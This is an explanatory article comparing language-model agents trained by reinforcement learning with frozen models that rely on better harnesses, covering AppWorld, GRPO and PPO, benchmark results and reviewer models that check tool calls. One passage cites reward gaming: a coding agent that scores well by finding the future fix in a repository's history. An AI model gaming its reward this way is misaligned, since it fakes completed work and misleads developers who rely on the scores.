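# Do language-model agents trained by interaction outperform frozen models that call tools?

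## What is being compared

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by having a language model act, read the result and act again until the task ends. This lets the kind of model that answers questions in a chatbot repair a bug in a code repository, fill in a spreadsheet or search the web for an hour. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, supplies the instructions, carries out any actions specified in the text and returns the results. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues describe an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

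Developers can improve an agent in two ways. They can leave the model unchanged and improve its tools and instructions, or they can train the model on the results of its own attempts. People who build agents disagree about which is more worthwhile, partly because they are comparing different things under the same names.

### One task, step by step

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) gives an example of the loop. A user owes Alice and Bob money for a trip to Maui. Both have texted the amount, and the user asks the agent to pay them through Venmo, a payment app.

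The model first writes a line of code that searches the phone's text messages for Alice's name and a dollar sign. The harness runs the line, and the phone app returns messages from two people. Alice A asks about the gym at eight, and Alice B writes that the user owes her a third of the $330 hotel bill. The model then writes a few more lines that divide 330 by 3, look up the Venmo account that belongs to Alice B's phone number, and send the money. It gets back a confirmation that $110 went to Alice B. Next, it looks for Bob's messages, and finally tells the user that it has paid Alice B $110 and Bob C $50.

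Each of those requests is a tool call, and most of them go through an API, the interface a program offers to other programs. The order matters because the user's request doesn't specify which Alice is meant, and an agent that skipped the first search could easily send $110 to somebody from the gym.

The model has two kinds of memory, its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets, and they don't change during the errand. The context is the text the model can read at a given moment: the instructions, the tool descriptions, the request, and every call and result so far. What the agent found out about Alice B is in the context, so it disappears when the session ends unless somebody saves it.

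An agent's environment is whatever it acts on. AppWorld is a benchmark made up of errands like this one, with nine simulated apps, 457 API functions and a database that changes when the agent sends a message or a payment. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the request to the closing message, and the reward is the score it earns. AppWorld computes the reward with automatic tests, which check that the requested changes happened, that nothing else changed and that any final answer is correct. Chen and colleagues give each rollout a reward of m/M, where M is the number of tests for the task and m is the number passed, so an agent that pays Alice but forgets Bob can still earn a partial reward. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, train in the same environment but give a reward of 1 if the rollout passes every test and 0 otherwise.

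### Three ways to build the agent

The simplest agent has frozen weights and a fixed prompt. A developer writes the instructions, describes the tools and connects an existing model, and every task then starts from the same prompt. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call this approach "prompting as plug-and-play" in their survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*.

An agent with learned context also has frozen weights, but its context improves with experience. After a payment to the wrong person, the system might add a note that two contacts can share a first name, so it should check the surname before paying. Every later rollout starts with that note in the context. Pu and colleagues classify such systems, with their "evolving playbooks and procedural memory", as training-free methods, alongside agents whose prompts never change. This is accurate about the weights, but it groups agents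 that learn from the environment with agents that don't. It seems better to keep them separate, since the dispute is about learning from the environment.

The remaining option is to train the weights in the target environment. The model attempts the same tasks many times, the tests score each attempt, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actions in the better attempts more likely. Chen and colleagues did this with only 72 tasks, drawn from 24 scenarios. If it works, the habit of checking surnames ends up in the weights, and nobody has to write it down. Supervised fine-tuning also changes the weights, but it trains the model to imitate recorded examples of correct behaviour rather than to learn from its own successes and failures. Laboratories often use it before reinforcement learning.

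### A short history

Prompted and trained agents are about equally old. WebGPT, from 2021, browsed the web to gather evidence for long answers and was trained with human feedback. ReAct, first posted in October 2022, used only a prompt to get a model to alternate written reasoning with actions. Lambert, in the lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, calls this interleaving the pattern that every modern agent still uses. Toolformer, from 2023, had a model insert possible API calls into its own training text, ran the calls, kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict, and fine-tuned the model on the text with those calls. In the same period, Reflexion had agents write reflections on failed attempts and reuse them in later ones, an early form of learned context. Other groups fine-tuned models on examples covering thousands of real APIs.

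Until early 2025, reinforcement learning in interactive environments had mostly meant text games, simulated web shops and similar small worlds. Chen and colleagues described their work that year as, to their knowledge, the first reported use of reinforcement learning on agents that act across several apps through direct API calls. The method then spread quickly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) lists Search-R1, which trained models to search over several rounds while reasoning, and ToRL and ReTool, which trained them to run code while reasoning. Companies moved at least as fast as academic groups. Moonshot AI trained *Kimi-Researcher* with end-to-end reinforcement learning, which it preferred to imitation partly because recorded examples are tied to particular versions of tools and become outdated. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the company's general-purpose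 model of July 2025 had improved "through interactions with real and synthetic environments" before its public release.

### What a frozen model has already learned

A frozen model is one whose weights are not changed for the task at hand, though it may have been trained to use tools earlier. Most leading models now receive extensive tool training before release, so comparing trained agents with frozen models is no longer a simple comparison between models with and without such training.

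The fullest account comes from NVIDIA, in its report on an open model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The team first fine-tuned the model on recorded material that included attempts to fix real software issues, collected through four different harnesses. It then ran reinforcement learning across all its environments at once, among them terminal use, office work, software engineering, search and general tool calling, alongside mathematics, chat and safety. The team deliberately varied the harnesses so that the model would not come to depend on one of them. Finally it trained more than ten specialised teacher models and used them to score the main model's own outputs, token by token. The report gives scores after each stage:

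| Benchmark | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TauBench Telecom (customer service) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 92.9 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 |

Someone who downloads this model, writes a prompt and scores 92.9 on the telecom tasks has built a frozen agent by any normal definition. Yet the model gained about 37 of those points after the imitation stage. The table doesn't isolate the effect of interaction, because the reinforcement learning stage also included many tasks without tools. Its first column doesn't show an untrained model either, because the imitation data already included examples of agents doing tasks.

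Companies with closed models publish less, but what they publish points the same way. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had used reinforcement learning to train o3 and o4-mini to use tools and to judge when to use them. OpenAI's launch page for its 2026 flagship, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "targeted training for professional environments" but does not list the environments. For Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, Lambert cites a count of 51,219,741 sandboxes (the sealed-off computers in which rollouts run) created during training. Some of them held mock versions of Gmail, Notion and Slack.

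Training can also make a model depend on a particular harness. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 was trained with all its earlier reasoning kept in the context, and warns that its output "may become highly unstable" in a harness that fails to pass the reasoning back. A frozen model can therefore do badly in a comparison because the harness doesn't match its training, rather than because its weights are frozen.

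The open question is mostly whether further training in the target environment adds to the broad training a model has already had. The answer can change from year to year as broad training grows. Chen and colleagues published their comparison with OpenAI's o1 about two months before OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and a lead over a frozen model of that time is weak evidence of a lead over the frozen models of late 2026.

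### Three comparisons that people confuse

The cleanest experiment tests one model before and after training. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and raised its success rate on AppWorld's normal test tasks from 39.2% to 71.3%. The model, tasks and tools are the same in both tests, so the improvement comes from the training. Pu and colleagues report a rise of more than 50 points for a 14-billion-parameter model in the same environment. Gains can be much smaller. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a simulated tool server that raised a model's score from 48 to 56 on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that need several rounds of tool calls.

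The measured gain from training depends heavily on how well the model already performs in its harness. Lambert cites an NVIDIA experiment, Polar, that used one model, one training algorithm and one set of software tasks in two harnesses. In the Codex harness, which was unfamiliar to the model, training raised the score from 3.8 to 26.4. In Qwen Code, which the model already handled well, the score rose from 34.6 to 35.2. Most of the Codex gain probably came from familiarity with the harness, so the Codex figures alone would overstate how much training improved the model's ability to repair software. The experiment also does not show whether a better prompt or a page of notes could have produced the same gain for less money.

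Another comparison sets a small trained model against large frozen ones. On AppWorld, the trained 32-billion-parameter agent scored 71.3%, against 61.9% for OpenAI's o1 and 48.8% for its GPT-4o. This helps someone choosing what to deploy, because it shows that training can make up for size in one environment. It doesn't show how much of the gap comes from training, since the models also differ in original data, size and manner of reasoning. Pu and colleagues warn that the entries in their chart of AppWorld results differ in underlying model, harness and sampling, so the order "places families rather than ranking systems on one axis". The trained agent had also practised on 72 AppWorld tasks, while o1 had seen none, so a fairer comparison would give o1 notes written from those same tasks.

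The most useful comparison for a buyer would give each side the same total budget for training, building environments and running the agent. Such tests are rare, and Chen and colleagues did not run one. According to Lambert, a standard training run for one 9-billion-parameter terminal agent takes eight nodes of H100 chips for two to three days, plus about $3,150 for sandboxes. A developer with a frozen model could spend that money on a larger model, more attempts per task or weeks of work on the prompt. The result also depends on volume. If training costs F and then saves s on every task, at equal quality, it pays for itself after F/s tasks. With hypothetical figures of $10,000 and ten cents, that is 100,000 tasks, which is a small number for a payment company but far more than a small office would need.

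### Counting successes

Most of the figures above are success rates, meaning the share of tasks that an agent completes when it gets one attempt at each. Two other measures cover repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. For example, if p is 80%, pass@3 is 99.2% and pass^3 is 51.2%.

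Whether pass@k or pass^k matters more depends on the job. When a program can check the attempts and keep a good one, as with code that has to pass tests, pass@k fairly describes what the user gets. It doesn't for payments, because a correct second attempt doesn't recover money already sent to the wrong person. Lambert notes that τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with users as well as tools, reports pass^k to measure reliability.

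The assumption that attempts are independent is often badly wrong. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what software does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If attempts were independent and the chance of success were the same on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four. The model evidently fails some tasks nearly every time, so repeated attempts at those tasks help little. In the extreme case, an agent that always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and never solves the rest scores 80% on success rate, pass@3 and pass^3.

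AppWorld has its own stricter measure, which counts a scenario as complete only if the agent succeeds on all three variants of a task. This resembles pass^3, which instead requires success on three attempts at the same task. Chen and colleagues' model scored 18.6% on AppWorld's measure before training and 53.6% after.

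## The case for training agents by interaction

People who favour interactive training usually begin by arguing about where models can get new abilities. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that language models owe their breadth to human data, that the human data that can still improve strong models is running out, and that further progress has to come from what agents learn by acting. Silver led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton helped found reinforcement learning as a field, so they write as advocates.

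### The argument from experience

A model that learns by imitation picks up the errors in its examples along with the skill. Silver and Sutton imagine that a model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by animism, and that one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. More examples from the same period would not have helped either model, because people replaced those ideas by testing them against the world.

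Silver and Sutton have a similar complaint about rewards. If an expert judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences, the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened afterwards, such as the student's exam results when the agent is a language tutor. AppWorld's tests are grounded because they inspect the database after the agent has acted.

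This ceiling matters a great deal for proving new theorems but little for errands like paying Alice, which any careful person can do. For ordinary errands, the bigger problem with imitation is that recorded examples mostly show tasks going well. If an agent has a 2% chance at each step of doing something that leads to a situation unlike any in its examples, it has only about a 36% chance of avoiding this over a 50-step task (0.98^50). From then on, the examples offer little guidance. An agent that trains on its own rollouts encounters the situations its mistakes produce, and it scores higher when it recovers from them. Chen and colleagues found that after training, their AppWorld agent gave up on a failed API call about a third as often as before.

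Examples can also include mistakes. *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and Xlang Lab, 2026) describes an Alibaba agent that operates a computer from screenshots. The human recordings collected for it include recovery from errors, but people probably make mistakes in different places from a model that misreads a screenshot.

Experience is also available in much larger amounts than human examples. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by humans, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. But a proof checker is close to an ideal environment, because it is fast, cheap to run and almost never wrong. In office software, an agent can make as many attempts as the developer will pay for, but somebody has to supply tasks with reliable tests. *Qwen-CUA*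 needed about 40,000 such tasks. The amount of useful experience therefore depends on the number of checkable tasks, which is large but not unlimited.

Junyang Lin, who worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, makes a more practical case in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. He describes a shift "from the era of training models to the era of training agents". He argues that an agent has to decide when to stop thinking and act, use noisy or partial results, and revise its plan after a failure, whereas a model that only writes out long solutions can mostly avoid this. He expects the competitive edge to come from better environments and tighter links between training and deployment. He thinks the hardest problem is reward gaming, in which the model earns a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a coding agent might find the future fix in the repository's history.

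The argument from experience doesn't quite show that developers should change the weights. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton define reinforcement learning as any adaptation by trial and error, including adaptation in context. By that definition, a frozen model whose notes improve after each failure is also learning from experience. Their argument counts against an agent that starts every task from the same prompt. The case for training the weights also requires that agents learn better from experience by updating their weights than by updating their notes, which only experiments can settle.

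Current practice also differs from what Silver and Sutton had in mind. They want agents that go on learning for years in one continuous stream, whereas the developers discussed below train a model on separate rollouts and stop updating its weights once they release it. Sutton has since cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his cofounder, Khurram Javed, call synthetic data "a big mistake" and say the world is far more complex than any simulator. That criticism seems to apply to the mock websites that *Qwen-CUA* partly uses. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is relying on the methods that DeepMind used for games, and Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, puts its value at $5 billion.

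### How the training works

Training alternates between what Wolfe, in *Agentic RL*, describes as rollouts, in which the model attempts a batch of tasks, and policy updates. The "policy" is the model in its role of choosing actions. Each update changes the model slightly before it attempts the next batch.

The model makes several attempts, or rollouts, at each task. Each starts in a fresh copy of the environment, so a payment made in one doesn't appear in another. *Qwen-CUA* samples 20 rollouts per task, discards any that failed for technical reasons and keeps the first 16 of the rest. A program then scores the rollouts, and the training algorithm uses the scores to update the model's weights.

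Let θ stand for all the weights and J(θ) for the average reward that the model earns. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[ A(x) ∇ log p_θ(x | c) ]

Here c is the task's prompt, x is one rollout, and p_θ(x | c) is the probability that a model with weights θ produces that rollout. ∇ means the rate of change with respect to each weight, and E means the average over rollouts sampled from the model. A(x) is the rollout's advantage, which is how much better it did than expected. ∇ log p_θ(x | c) is the change to the weights that would make the rollout more likely. The advantage scales that change, and reverses it if the rollout did worse than expected.

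The developer can use the formula without knowing how the environment works inside. For Venmo, it is enough to run the app and read the score. J is the sum, over all possible rollouts, of each rollout's probability times its reward. The rate of change of a probability equals the probability times the rate of change of its logarithm, so the slope of J is also an average over rollouts and can be estimated from a sample.

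#### From scores to advantages

A simple way to define "better than expected" is to compare each rollout with the others on the same task. With K rollouts, where R_k is the score of rollout k, its leave-one-out advantage is

A_k = R_k − (sum of the other K − 1 scores) / (K − 1)

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the Maui errand from the previous section. One pays both friends and scores 1, two pay only one friend and score 0.5 each, and one sends the money to somebody from the gym and scores 0. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the average score of the other three. That gives 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 for the best attempt, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for each of the two that paid one friend, and 0 − 0.67 = −0.67 for the worst. The update makes the successful attempt more likely and the gym payment less likely, and the two half-successes have no effect.

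Training can therefore reinforce a behaviour early on and discourage it later. An attempt that pays one friend has an advantage of 0.5 if the other three attempts all score 0, and −0.5 if they all score 1. If all four attempts score the same, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. This is why *Qwen-CUA* first runs eight trial attempts at each task and keeps only the tasks that the model solves in some attempts but not others.

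Subtracting the other rollouts' average score makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Without it, every positive score would push up the probability of its rollout, even a mediocre one. The subtraction doesn't bias the gradient, because the average doesn't depend on what happened in rollout k.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is the most common algorithm for training agents. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, give its advantage as the rollout's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The division can change the result a lot:

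| Scores of the four rollouts | Leave-one-out advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.67, 0, 0, −0.67 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 0.52, 0.5, 0.5, 0.48 | 0.03, 0, 0, −0.03 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

The rollouts in the second row are nearly equal, yet GRPO gives the 0.04 difference between the best and the worst the same weight as the difference between success and a misdirected payment. The Cursor Research Team (2026), in *Composer 2 Technical Report*, dropped the division for this reason. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, includes small terms for style and brevity in its rewards. When every rollout in a group is equally correct, only those terms differ, and the division would magnify them. Chen and colleagues also scored about nine points higher on AppWorld without the division, but *Qwen-CUA* keeps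 it.

#### Which tokens to update

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the log probability of a rollout is a sum over its tokens. The model wrote only some of the tokens in an agent's rollout. The message "Gym at 8am?" came from the phone app, whose behavior doesn't depend on the model's weights, so the message's tokens contribute nothing to the gradient. Training software uses a mask, a list that marks which tokens count, to leave tool results, instructions and screenshots out of the update. They stay in the context, where they influence what the model writes next. Without the mask, training would also teach the model to predict the contents of tool results, which doesn't help an agent that should fetch them.

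Whether text counts in training depends on who wrote it, and this can be useful. Cursor's model Composer 2 summarises its own work when a task outgrows its context, then continues from the summary. Because the model wrote the summary, those tokens count, so training makes summaries that lead to a good final score more likely and ones that lose an important detail less likely.

All the model's tokens in a rollout share the same advantage, which is a crude way to assign credit. In the attempt that paid the wrong person, training makes the sensible opening search less likely along with the bad payment. When the same search appears in successful attempts, training makes it more likely, so the errors tend to cancel with enough rollouts. The errors are much harder to average out when tasks are long and rewards are rare.

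#### Limiting the step

Rollouts are expensive, so developers like to make several updates from each batch. After the first update, however, the model is no longer the one that produced the rollouts. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm from which GRPO takes its form, deals with this by limiting how far each token's probability can move. It maximises

L(θ) = E[ (1/n) Σ min( w_t A, clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) ]

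where the sum runs over the n tokens that the model wrote, A is the rollout's advantage, and

w_t = p_θ(x_t | h_t) / p_old(x_t | h_t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, h_t is everything in the context before it, and p_old is the model that produced the rollout, so the ratio w_t is 1 before any update. The clip function raises a ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers a ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε, where ε is a small number the developer chooses.

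Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old model gave a token in the best rollout a probability of 0.30. Updates can raise it to 0.36. Above that, the clipped term is smaller and does not change with the weights, so the upward push stops until the model collects new rollouts. For a token in the worst rollout that also started at 0.30, the downward push stops at 0.24. If other updates have raised that token's probability to 0.45, the unclipped term is smaller, so the objective still pushes the probability down.

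Developers alter nearly every part of this formula. Cursor's team removed the division by n. That division makes each token in a long failure count for less than each token in a short one. *Qwen-CUA* replaces the sharp cut-off with a smooth one. At its settings, if a token in a good rollout has doubled in probability, it keeps about 79% of its normal weight. Wolfe reports that GLM-5.2's developers gave up group comparisons and went back to PPO with a critic, a model that estimates the advantage of each token. Very long tasks had split their rollouts into uneven numbers of pieces, which made the groups hard to compare.

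### Before and after, in three kinds of work

*Qwen-CUA* tests the method on a 397-billion-parameter model that was already good at the job. The model sees only screenshots and acts only through the mouse and keyboard. In the last round of development, the team ran reinforcement learning for 1,000 updates on 512 H200 chips, which took about five days. The average score on held-out tasks from several kinds of application rose from 0.734 before this stage to 0.770 after 800 updates, then fell to 0.762 by the end. The team kept the 800-update version. Picking the version with the highest score slightly overstates the improvement, so the true gain may be closer to 0.03 than 0.04.

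The finished agent's lead over Qwen3.7, an earlier general model, is much larger, but it doesn't isolate the effect of interaction. The agent scores 86.2 against Qwen3.7's 73.3 on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 360 desktop tasks, and completes 18.5% of the much longer workflows in OSWorld 2.0 against 2.5%. The agent did not start from Qwen3.7, and some of Qwen3.7's scores come from runs without its extended reasoning. The agent also learned from new human recordings and from demonstrations by stronger teacher models, though interaction helped with those too, because the team used each version's failures to decide what to collect next. Interaction therefore probably contributed more than the gain of 3.6 points but less than the gap of 12.9.

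In software, Cursor's team began with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters. They trained it further on text that was mostly code, fine-tuned it briefly on examples, and then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks inside a copy of Cursor's harness. The model's score rose from 36.0 to 61.3 on CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineers, and from 47.3 to 61.7 on Terminal-Bench.

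Some of the gain came from the additional pretraining on code. In a side experiment on a smaller model, Cursor's team found that more of this pretraining led to higher rewards after the same reinforcement learning. Familiarity with the harness also affects the scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software repairs in several programming languages, Kimi K2.5 scores 65.1 in Cursor's harness, but Moonshot reports 73.0. Composer 2 scores 73.7, a gain of 8.6 points over the first baseline and 0.7 over the second.

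*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) compared small models that answer questions with a search engine over Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, Qwen3-4B answered 30.4% correctly with a standard prompt that alternates reasoning and searching, and 44.8% after training with the Search-R1 method. Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.9% to 46.6%. Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's much larger open-weight model, also more than doubled its BrowseComp score during its broader reinforcement learning stage.

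Chen, Zong and colleagues also found that training can lead a model to search more than it needs to. They took questions that the model had answered correctly early in training with at most two searches, and checked them again 220 steps later. The model now made considerably more searches for the same questions, and it got some of them wrong because the extra results misled it. A reward based only on correct answers does not discourage unnecessary searches. When they added training examples that favoured the shortest successful route, Qwen3-4B made 18% fewer calls than under ordinary training and answered slightly more questions correctly.

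### Did the models simply start out weak?

Raw gains are hard to compare across such different starting points. It helps to ask how much of the distance to a perfect score each model covered:

| Test and model | Before | After | Share of the gap closed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out computer tasks, *Qwen-CUA* | 73.4 | 77.0 | 14% | Reinforcement learning only |
| Terminal-Bench, Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 | 47.3 | 61.7 | 27% | Code reading, examples and reinforcement learning |
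| CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 | 36.0 | 61.3 | 40% | The same |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 30.4 | 44.8 | 21% | Reinforcement learning in place of a standard prompt |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 | 46.6 | 45% | The same |

One objection is that the largest gains come from models that could barely do the task before training, and the search results support it. The two small models started almost 28 points apart and finished within two points of each other, so the size of each gain depended mostly on the starting score. A 7-billion-parameter model that answers 3% of questions with a search engine at hand is probably failing to operate the search loop at all. Training fixes that, but better software also fixes part of it. When Chen, Zong and colleagues ran the older model with Search-o1, a better search workflow, its score rose from 2.9% to 18.5% without training. Measured against Search-o1,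 the gain from training falls from 44 points to 28 for the older model, and from 14 to just under 10 for the newer one.

Still, the objection doesn't explain every gain. Kimi K2.5 was a strong general model, and it gained 11 points on Terminal-Bench even when measured from Moonshot's own higher baseline of 50.8. *Qwen-CUA* reports the cleanest result from a strong starting model, with reinforcement learning alone adding a few points, though only a few for about 61,000 chip-hours.

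Whether a model is weak also seems to depend more on its practice at a particular kind of task than on its general ability. In its reinforcement learning stage, Nemotron 3 Ultra gained 27 points on simulated telecom support but only 2.3 on the software repairs in SWE-Bench Verified, where it had started with a higher score. If this pattern is general, a company with unusual internal software has more to gain from interactive training than one whose tasks resemble the public benchmarks, because even the best model starts out unpractised on the unusual software.

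A customer might care less about a model's starting score than about how the trained model compares with the best general model available to rent at the time. On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored 61.3, above Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) but below GPT-5.4 (63.9). Its clearest advantage was that it cost much less to run than models of similar accuracy. *Qwen-CUA* beat Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified, 86.2 to 83.4, but trailed it on OSWorld 2.0, 18.5 to 20.3. Specialised training brought these agents roughly level with the leading general models of early and mid-2026.

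## The case for frozen models with tools

People who use frozen models rely on others to improve them, and in 2026 those improvements have been large. AutomationBench, from the automation company Zapier, gives agents business workflows to complete in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and similar apps. Artificial Analysis (2026), an evaluation company, ran 657 of its tasks in July and scored each model by the share of objectives it completed without breaking any of the task's rules. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 48.6%. Gemini 4 Neon now leads the company's *AutomationBench-AA* ranking with 79.3%. Suppose a company had spent July training its own model to beat Fable 5 by 20 points, which is more than Composer 2 gained on Terminal-Bench. If the test hasn't changed, that model would now be about 11 points behind one that anybody can rent.

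Scores on other tests have also risen. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent's full-automation rate on a set of remote-work projects rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months, though the newer models also had better harnesses. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scores are far above those in *Qwen-CUA*, probably because OpenAI counts success differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists two successors to Fable 5, both released within about five months of that July test.

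### What a developer can rent and what it can train

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their leading models, so a company that wants full control over training usually has to start from an open-weight model. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) show how large a disadvantage this can be. They built 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group or checking a bill, from clusters of more than ten million real requests. Each task comes with a messy folder of files, some out of date, and an attempt passes only if it meets every requirement for correctness and safety.

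In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 61.9%, GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 58.7%. The best of the DeepSeek and Kimi models, whose developers usually release the weights, passed 39.7%. An attempt with Sol cost an estimated $0.19, compared with $1.10 with Astra, which weakens the argument that only a small custom model can be cheap.

These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, partly because the grading is strict. On the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name the files that supported the choice. A developer could probably fix many of these failures by having the harness check for the file names before it accepts an answer.

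Another attraction of frozen models is that developers can correct an agent's mistakes in code. To stop an agent from paying the wrong Alice, a developer can add a few lines that block any Venmo payment unless the recipient's phone number matches the one that sent the request. Anyone can read what those lines do, whereas a trained habit of checking surnames is spread across billions of weights, and developers have to test the agent to learn how often it holds.

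However, quick changes to a harness do not always improve it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites research that found popular harnesses have more than two releases a day. That research also tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness on a fixed model and found no significant gain, while token use nearly doubled.

### How a harness raises performance

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into six parts, each with its own job: presenting the environment to the model, choosing what goes into the context, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing files and progress, and checking the work. A developer can improve each part without changing the model's weights.

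The simplest improvement is often a better tool description. The model's only information about a tool is its name, its description and the arguments it accepts. If two payment functions have similar names and neither description mentions that payments are final, the model lacks the information to choose safely. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) kept the model fixed and compared vague, structured and carefully guarded contexts. Clearer tool descriptions were associated with better tool use, and the weakest context could cost the least per call while producing the most dangerous behaviour. Bousetouane's company makes the scoring software, so an independent replication would be useful.

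The harness also controls what the model reads at each step. Long tasks can overflow the context, so many harnesses summarise the earlier steps. One of the three harnesses that Liu and Han tested, mini-SWE-agent, doesn't. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 45 hard software repairs, overflow ended 11 attempts in mini-SWE-agent and at most one in either of the others. The other harnesses failed most of the same tasks anyway, so overflow reduced the number of successful repairs by less than those 11 attempts suggest. Bousetouane points out that summaries can drop a detail that the agent needs later for safety or for a tool call.

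Small design choices in the harness matter most when errors occur. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 192 failures and found that the model began the repair itself in 180 of them. The harness mostly has to report the failure to the model. The PI harness sets no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs hung on a final command that never returned, and the model received no notice of the problem. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failures. That rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them because the model Kimi K3 kept sending an edit request without the text to insert. A third harness, openJiuwen, prompts the model to continue when a length limit cuts off its output. This kept 100 runs going, 48 of which went on to earn some credit.

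### A second model that checks each call

A harness can also have another model review a tool call before running it. In *Reinforced Agent*, Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) tested this at Apple with GPT-4o as the agent. When the agent proposes a call, the reviewer either approves it or explains what is wrong. The agent then revises the call, for up to two or five rounds depending on the version, before the harness runs it. In one example, the agent tried to book a flight without checking for free seats, and the reviewer pointed out that the airline's policy required the check.

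On τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service conversations, review raised the average success rate from 48.7% to 55.8%. But all of the gain came from one of the three kinds of customer service:

| Kind of service | No reviewer | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 42.0% | 40.7% |
| Retail | 62.9% | 62.6% |
| Telecom | 41.2% | 64.0% |

On BFCL, a test of single tool calls, the best reviewer raised accuracy from 90.9% to 92.5% when a suitable tool existed, and from 84.9% to 90.4% when the right response was to call no tool. Another program had automatically improved that reviewer's prompt.

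The reviewer also caused problems. At first it rejected correct tool calls as incomplete because they contained no results, even though the calls had not been run yet. This led to needless rounds in 23% of cases, which fell to 8% after a short instruction explained that a tool call is complete without results. On τ²-Bench, a longer, benchmark-specific prompt scored 52.9%, below the generic prompt's 55.8%. As shares of the remaining failures, policy violations fell from 31% to 18%, while excess talk rose from 10% to 27%.

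Whether a reviewer is worth having depends on how good the agent already is. Let a be the agent's accuracy without review, h the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes and d the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Accuracy with review is then

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)h

A reviewer raises an agent's accuracy, a, only if h/d is greater than a/(1 − a), where h is the fraction of wrong answers it fixes and d is the fraction of correct answers it spoils. An agent that is right half the time benefits from any reviewer that fixes errors at a higher rate than it spoils correct answers. If the agent is right 90% of the time, the rate of fixing has to be more than nine times the rate of spoiling. Reviewers therefore have to become much more careful as models improve if they are to be useful.

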